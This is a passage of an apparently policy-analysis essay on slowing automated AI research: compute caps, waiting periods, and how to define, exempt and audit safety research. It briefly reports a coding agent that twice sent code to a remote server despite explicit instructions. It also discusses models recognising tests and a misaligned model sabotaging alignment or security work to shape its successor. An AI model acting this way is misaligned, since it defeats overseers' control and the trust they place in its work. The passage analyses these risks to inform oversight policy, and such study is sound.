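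In an example from Larsen and Dean, capability research falls from 66% of a company's compute to 20%. Other research rises only from 4% to 11%, while the share that serves customers rises from 19% to 51%. If all the other research were safety research, Gan's formulas would put capability research at 55% of its old pace and safety learning at 133%. The ratio of safety learning to capability research would then be 2.4 times as high, with more of the gain coming from the slowdown than from the extra safety research. A company that wanted to favor safety research more could give it more of the freed compute, though with diminishing returns.

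The size of the slowdown is uncertain. Cutting research compute to a tenth would make capability research about three times slower under Gan's square-root rule, but about six times slower under the AI Futures Project's model described earlier. The second estimate assumes the company has less computing power for its agents and final training runs as well as its experiments.

A cap set as a share of computing power also allows more capability research as the company buys more chips. If computing power doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, 15% of the total will equal 66% of the original total after about 13 months. Westover suggests avoiding this problem by limiting capability research to a fixed amount, such as 10% of what the company was spending on compute at the end of 2026.

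The AI Futures Project itself raises the main objection, which is that a constant share adds most of its time while AI is still relatively weak. Extra time is more valuable later, when the danger is greater and AI can help more with safety research. Under Gan's formulas, cutting capability research to 7.7% of compute stretches an 18-month takeoff to 30 months. About 11 of the 12 extra months come before AI has covered half the distance to the final milestone, although three-quarters of the danger in a full-speed takeoff lies in the second half.

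How much this matters depends on whether early safety research still protects against later models. If it does, the early months are valuable as long as safety researchers have enough chips to use them. Gan compares the best times for a company to start a 12-month pause that moves its research compute to safety. If each month of safety research is equally productive and its results stay useful, the company should pause at the start. If safety research becomes three times as productive over the takeoff and half of the early knowledge becomes useless, the company should start the pause in month 9. But the later pause cuts the chance of catastrophe by 48 percentage points, only three more than an immediate pause would.

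Early delay can also be safer if a rival keeps racing. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, requiring capability research to use older models lowers the risk from the leading country's own AI but raises the risk for the world. The slowdown comes late, so the rival can catch up when both have very capable AI. A ceiling on monthly risk has the same problem, while compute floors spread the delay over the whole takeoff.

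Lifland and Dean (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, consider a compute cap about as good as a requirement to use older models, or slightly better. Ignoring politics, they would combine the two, because the cap slows research immediately and the requirement has more effect later.

The AI Futures Project proposes a minimum share for safety research, starting at about 5% and later rising to perhaps 25%. Companies would have to publish this research, so they would gain little by passing off capability research as safety research. But a company may then keep its newest methods out of safety experiments to avoid revealing them, and so could learn less from those experiments about the models it is building.

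### Moving resources away from the riskiest research

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, proposed a more selective rule in 2026. The government would specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks, and set thresholds for them. Once a company crossed a threshold, the government would give it incentives to move chips and staff out of that research. The company could reassign them to research that makes further automation safer, including work on society's ability to withstand AI-enabled attacks, or to serving customers and developing new uses for existing AI. Capability research below the thresholds could continue, and the institute thinks AI might still improve much faster than it does today.

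Setting permissions and computing power by the kind of task would hold back less of the useful work than a general cap, if people could identify the riskiest research. For example, a company might let agents speed up chip code but move resources away from a project in which they design their own successors with little human involvement. The permission rules described above could enforce that distinction inside the company.

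How much this would favor safety research over capability research depends on where the compute goes. Suppose a company cuts capability research from 50% of its compute to 30%. In Gan's formulas, the ratio of safety learning to capability research rises by a factor of 1.29 if the freed compute all goes to serving customers, and by 2.09 if it all goes to safety research. The proposal allows either, so a company following its commercial interest would probably choose customers. A minimum share for safety research would prevent this.

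The main weakness of the Institute for Progress's proposal is that it raises two difficult questions without settling them: which research the rule should cover and where the freed resources should go. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, makes a similar criticism of the whole debate, arguing that no one knows how a deliberate slowdown would work in practice. Westover's cliff argument is about safety cases, but it seems to apply here too. If the government sets the thresholds only after careful analysis, companies may cross them before it finishes.

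*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a shorter version of the proposal, says it is not certain that the benefits of slowing AI research outweigh the drawbacks, partly because the government might regulate badly. It therefore recommends preparing first, by having companies disclose more and by improving the technology for checking what they do. A compute cap needs much of the same preparation, because an auditor has to see how a company uses its chips before anyone can limit a particular use.

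## Who decides what counts as safety research?

An auditor can find out how many chips a job used, and probably whether it was training a model or running one. The job's purpose is harder to determine, but any restriction designed to favour safety research depends on it. A limit on job size applies whatever the job is for. But if a company exempts safety work from a waiting period, reserves computing power for it or builds special environments for it, somebody has to decide which work qualifies. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wants to slow capability gains so that work on preventing risks can keep up, which also assumes that people can tell the two apart.

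Companies don't yet keep the records needed to measure how much of their research is safety research. Anthropic estimates that about 6% of its research computing power went to safety, but Gan notes that the figure comes from best-effort labels for a single week of 2026. If a reviewer counted a tenth of the other 94% as safety research, the share would rise to about 15%.

### Tasks on the border

Suppose an agent trains a model to follow instructions better. The model becomes safer because it obeys more often when a user forbids it to delete files, but it also finishes more of the coding tasks that customers pay for. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of the company's safety goals, describes alignment as ensuring that models don't cause harm by themselves and consistently follow the company's constitution, which describes how Claude should behave. A definition this broad could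 cover a lot of ordinary post-training, which the forecast of ten areas counted as capability research. A stricter rule might exempt only training that leaves the model's general ability unchanged, but it would exclude good safety methods that also make the model more useful.

Interpretability experiments are hard to classify because nobody knows their results in advance. A researcher looking for the parts of a model involved in deception might switch off parts one at a time and notice that a fifth of them do nothing. A model designed without those parts would be cheaper to run, so the finding is valuable to capability researchers, even though the experiment was safety research by any reasonable standard. A company could exempt the experiment and hold back the finding until the waiting period ends, but this would achieve little because the finding would be just as useful then.

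Tools that speed up every experiment are probably the hardest to classify. Suppose an agent writes software for a safety team that cuts the time experiments take by a fifth, and the whole company adopts it. If experiments account for 60% of the time in a capability project and 30% in a safety project, the capability project now takes 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.88 times as long and the safety project 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.94 times as long. The tool counted as safety work when the team requested it, but it has sped up capability research more than safety research.

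A company could classify work by its purpose, the team that does it, or its effects. Purpose is the most natural test, but only the researchers really know it, and they may have two purposes at once. Anyone can check which team ordered a job, but people move between teams and take their projects and habits with them. Effects matter most, but they usually become clear only after the company has had to classify the work.

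### What spillovers do to the best share for safety

A spillover is a gain in capability that results from safety work, or the reverse. Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* is one of the few attempts to work out how much spillovers matter. In its model, a regulator divides a company's computing power between capability research, safety research and customers to minimize the chance of losing control of AI. The regulator can't delay any level of capability by more than 12 months or cut customers' service by more than a set amount, which in the main case is about two months of average service during the takeoff.

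The extra chips for safety can come from customers or from capability research. If customers give up the chips, they lose service immediately. If capability research gives them up, safety knowledge has longer to build up before each new level of capability, but customers wait longer for better models and for the chips that capability research will free when it finishes. With Gan's starting numbers, taking the chips from customers does less harm if customers could use more than 63.5% of the company's computing power at that point.

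The answer depends on how much the company already spends on research. If capability research starts with more than 64% of the computing power, it becomes the cheaper place to get more for safety work, however much customers could use. According to Anthropic's accounts, at least 73% of its spending on computing power in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers, and Gan concludes that extra safety work there should come out of capability research. But the 73% includes free users, internal use and some safety work, so whether Anthropic is past the threshold depends partly on what is labelled safety research.

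Gan models the spillover by letting a chip used for safety research do a fifth as much for capability as a chip used for capability research. If *x* and *s* are the shares of capability and safety research, and *x₀* and *s₀* their starting values, the pace of capability research relative to normal is

pace = √((x + 0.2s) / (x₀ + 0.2s₀))

In Gan's model, this spillover is a reason to do more safety research. Customers get better models sooner, which makes up for some of the service they lost, so the regulator can give safety research a larger share. A regulator who doesn't know whether there is a spillover has to pick a share that customers could tolerate without one. That share is 14.5% if customers can use all the chips that capability research will release. By a rough calculation from Gan's formulas, a regulator who knew about the spillover could raise it to about 19%, which would lower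 the chance of catastrophe from 58.7% to 53.2%.

This result depends on treating faster progress as a benefit to customers. If the safety share stays at 14.5%, the spillover raises the chance of catastrophe from 58.1% to 58.7%, because dangerous capabilities arrive sooner. Someone who mainly wanted to slow capability research would see the spillover only as a harm.

Gan tried 13 sets of assumptions about how safety research works, varying factors such as its productivity and whether its results still apply to stronger models. In the ten without a spillover from safety work to capability, a regulator who knew the truth could lower the chance of catastrophe by at most 0.28 percentage points. So in this model, finding out whether safety work advances capability is more useful than finding out how productive it is. But the size of the spillover is an assumption, and for training a model to follow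 instructions it could easily be much larger than a fifth.

Gan also assumes that the regulator can tell which chips are used for safety research. False labels would do more damage than spillovers from honestly labeled research. The table applies Gan's formulas to a company that starts with 50% of its computing power in capability research and 5% in safety research, then says it has moved 20% of its computing power from capability to safety.

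| What the moved chips really do | Capability research | Safety learning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research with no spillover | 0.77 | 1.62 | 2.09 |
| Safety research with a spillover of a fifth | 0.83 | 1.62 | 1.95 |
| Safety research that helps capability as much as capability research does | 1 | 1.62 | 1.62 |
| Half safety research, half capability research under a false label | 0.89 | 1.37 | 1.53 |
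| Capability research under a false label | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Complete spillover still leaves a better ratio than falsely labelling half of the transfer. A company could therefore be fairly generous with borderline tasks that have real value for safety, but it would need to keep out capability research that has none.

### Where companies make exceptions

Companies have a reason to skew what counts as safety research, because restrictions hurt them more in some areas than in others. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* describes a developer that will give up only a limited amount of usefulness for safety. The developer picks the measures that remove the most risk for the usefulness lost, and stops when it reaches its limit. People who want more safety can then either invent measures that sacrifice less usefulness or persuade the developer to give up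 more.

A company could apply control measures more strictly to safety research than to capability research, even if nobody there is hostile to safety research, because delaying it costs the company less. Suppose a company is considering whether to require approval for AI agents' commands on its capability and safety teams, and the rule would remove the same amount of risk on each. Delays to the capability team would cost the company $10 million a month in late products, while delays to the safety team would cost it $1 million. If the company is willing to lose up to $5 million a month, it would exempt the capability team and keep the rule for the safety team.

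Whether a company has reason to restrict safety research more than capability research depends on what it regards as useful. One of Redwood's definitions of usefulness is how fast a developer progresses towards its own goals, compared with how fast it would progress if it ignored the danger from its AIs. If making AI safe is one of those goals, delaying safety research reduces usefulness too. Redwood describes a "rushed reasonable developer", which agrees with safety advocates about the risks but has to hurry because of a rival. Such a developer might value a month of safety research as highly as a month of capability research, and would then have no reason to restrict safety research more.

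Many developers will care less about the risks than the people pressing them to be careful do. Redwood thinks the model can still work if those people choose the measures themselves. Employees who threaten to quit could do this fairly well, since they know the work and can see whether the company keeps its promises. They could ask the company to drop the approval rule for the safety team and spend the same $1 million on a measure that gives more protection and causes less delay.

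The model breaks down when the pressure comes from people with different beliefs or priorities, such as regulators, the public or poorly informed staff. The company then looks for the easiest way to satisfy them, which may do little for safety. Redwood thinks this case is plausibly the more important one. How easy a demand is to explain and verify then matters, as does who happens to like it. A public exemption for safety research does well on these criteria, but outsiders would find it hard to understand or check a promise to give safety teams quick access to model weights.

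The evidence on what companies do is mixed. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic warned in its share prospectus that safety measures could reduce its revenue and slow its capability gains relative to competitors. But Anthropic has sometimes accepted such losses. Amodei wrote in October 2026 that holding back its Mythos model from February to June had probably used up much of a several-month lead. When OpenAI had to move jobs to more secure environments in August, it moved safety and alignment work first.

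These were large decisions that many people knew about. The exceptions in Redwood's model could be much smaller, such as a manager letting one team skip a review before a deadline. No company seems to have published a count of such exceptions by type of research. A company could partly solve the problem by automatically giving safety teams any exception it grants a capability team for the same kind of access. That would be simple to administer, but each exception would then weaken the control measure in two places instead of one.

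### Can outsiders check the exemption?

Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself decides how far the safety exemption from its 14-day rule extends. It compares the rule to the written instructions that programmers give coding agents. One agent twice sent code to a remote server although its instructions forbade this in capital letters, and Tech Trenches concludes that a rule works only if software enforces it. It adds that Amodei makes the best case against the arrangement, because his essay announcing the rule warns against trusting self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

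Amodei had similarly conceded in September that although Anthropic's reports on its models run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). A company that reported on its own exemption would have the same freedom.

The best reply to this objection is that independent evaluators inside the company could check the exemption. Amodei wants a law that makes frontier companies host these embedded evaluators and give them roughly the access of an employee. In the passage that Lifland quotes and supports, their job would include verifying that safety practices "operate as described", which would naturally cover a waiting period. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI* lists the company's offices, systems and internal risk assessments among the things they should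 have access to. Evaluators could investigate incidents, examine training as well as finished models, and publish their findings within limits set by confidentiality and security.

Some of this outside access already exists. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, reported Anthropic's commitment in September. The Straits Times reports that the company agreed in October to let METR assess its models and safety practices, and according to Amodei, work with embedded evaluators had begun by the end of November. But Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, finds that companies have not given evaluators the same access as employees, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property. METR faced the same limits during its 11 weeks at Anthropic. It saw a lot of evidence that other outsiders could not, but it studied the speed of progress, and the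 published version of its study was heavily redacted.

Withholding intellectual property from evaluators makes it particularly hard for them to decide what counts as safety research. To judge whether an interpretability project also produced a cheaper model design, an evaluator has to understand the design. A company will want to hide that kind of discovery, so evaluators could have the least access in the cases where safety research is hardest to separate from capability research.

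An evaluator could inspect a random sample of jobs rather than all of them. Suppose a company runs 5,000 jobs on a new model during the waiting period and falsely labels 2% of them as safety research. An evaluator who picks 150 jobs at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one false label. If the evaluator recognises only half of the false labels, the chance falls to about 78%. The evaluator would need a complete log of the model, team and stated purpose for each job, and enough access to the code and results to see what the job did. The evaluator could also follow a sample of the results for several months to see whether any were used to train a more capable model. That would catch some of the spillovers nobody could have predicted, though too late to prevent them.

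Finding a false label has limited use if it has no consequences. Mowshowitz doubts that audits will have much force, and thinks a company could technically meet a reporting requirement without serving its purpose. Anthropic, for example, wrote one safety framework to comply with California's law and keeps a separate policy of its own. Under a voluntary rule, publication is probably the strongest penalty, so evaluators need to be free to publish what they find about the exemption.

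### The newest model at work on safety

Exempting safety research from the waiting period is risky even if a company honestly separates it from capability research, because the model that people understand least may already be helping to make later models safe. The forum comment *Would you agree that AI R&D and datacenter security are safety-critical domains* compares AI agents inside a company to employees who could betray it, for example by sabotaging its alignment or security work, so that one misaligned model could lead to another.

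Anthropic's rule has a safeguard against this. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company will use a new model for safety and security research during the wait only if it has confirmed that the model is safe to use internally. But that confirmation must rely largely on tests, which models increasingly recognise. If a day or two of testing could show whether a model is safe, there would be less need for a waiting period.

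The exemption may also cover some of the company's most sensitive work. An agent that writes alignment training data is doing safety research, but that data directly shapes how the model's successor behaves. For a misaligned model trying to pass on its aims, this task would probably be more useful than speeding up chip code.

Exempting safety researchers from a two-week wait has a fairly small benefit to weigh against this risk. At the invented speeds used earlier, 2 for the previous model and 2.4 for the new one, safety researchers who waited 14 days would lose about 2.3 days of progress per model. The exemption saves those days only if the new model's work is sound. If sabotage spoiled a sixth of the work, they would do just as well with the old model, since 2.4 × 5/6 = 2. This calculation treats spoiled work as merely wasted, but a false result that the company believed could do far more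 harm than a few lost days.

Exempting safety research from a waiting period leaves part of the danger in place but doesn't create it, because without the waiting period the same model would be doing both safety and capability research from the first day. Research on the new model is also much less risky than research done with its help. People or an older model can do much of the work of testing the new model, inspecting its activations and studying why it misbehaves. These studies help people find out whether they can trust the model, so delaying them would defeat much of the purpose of waiting.

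A company could therefore exempt studies of the new model immediately, but let the model help with other safety research only where a reliable score or a repeated experiment can confirm the result. Work on alignment training for the model's successor could wait the full 14 days. This narrower exemption would favor safety research less, and it would require a second distinction, between studying a model and using its help. That distinction should be easier to check, because logs can record whether the model was the subject of an experiment or wrote the code for it.
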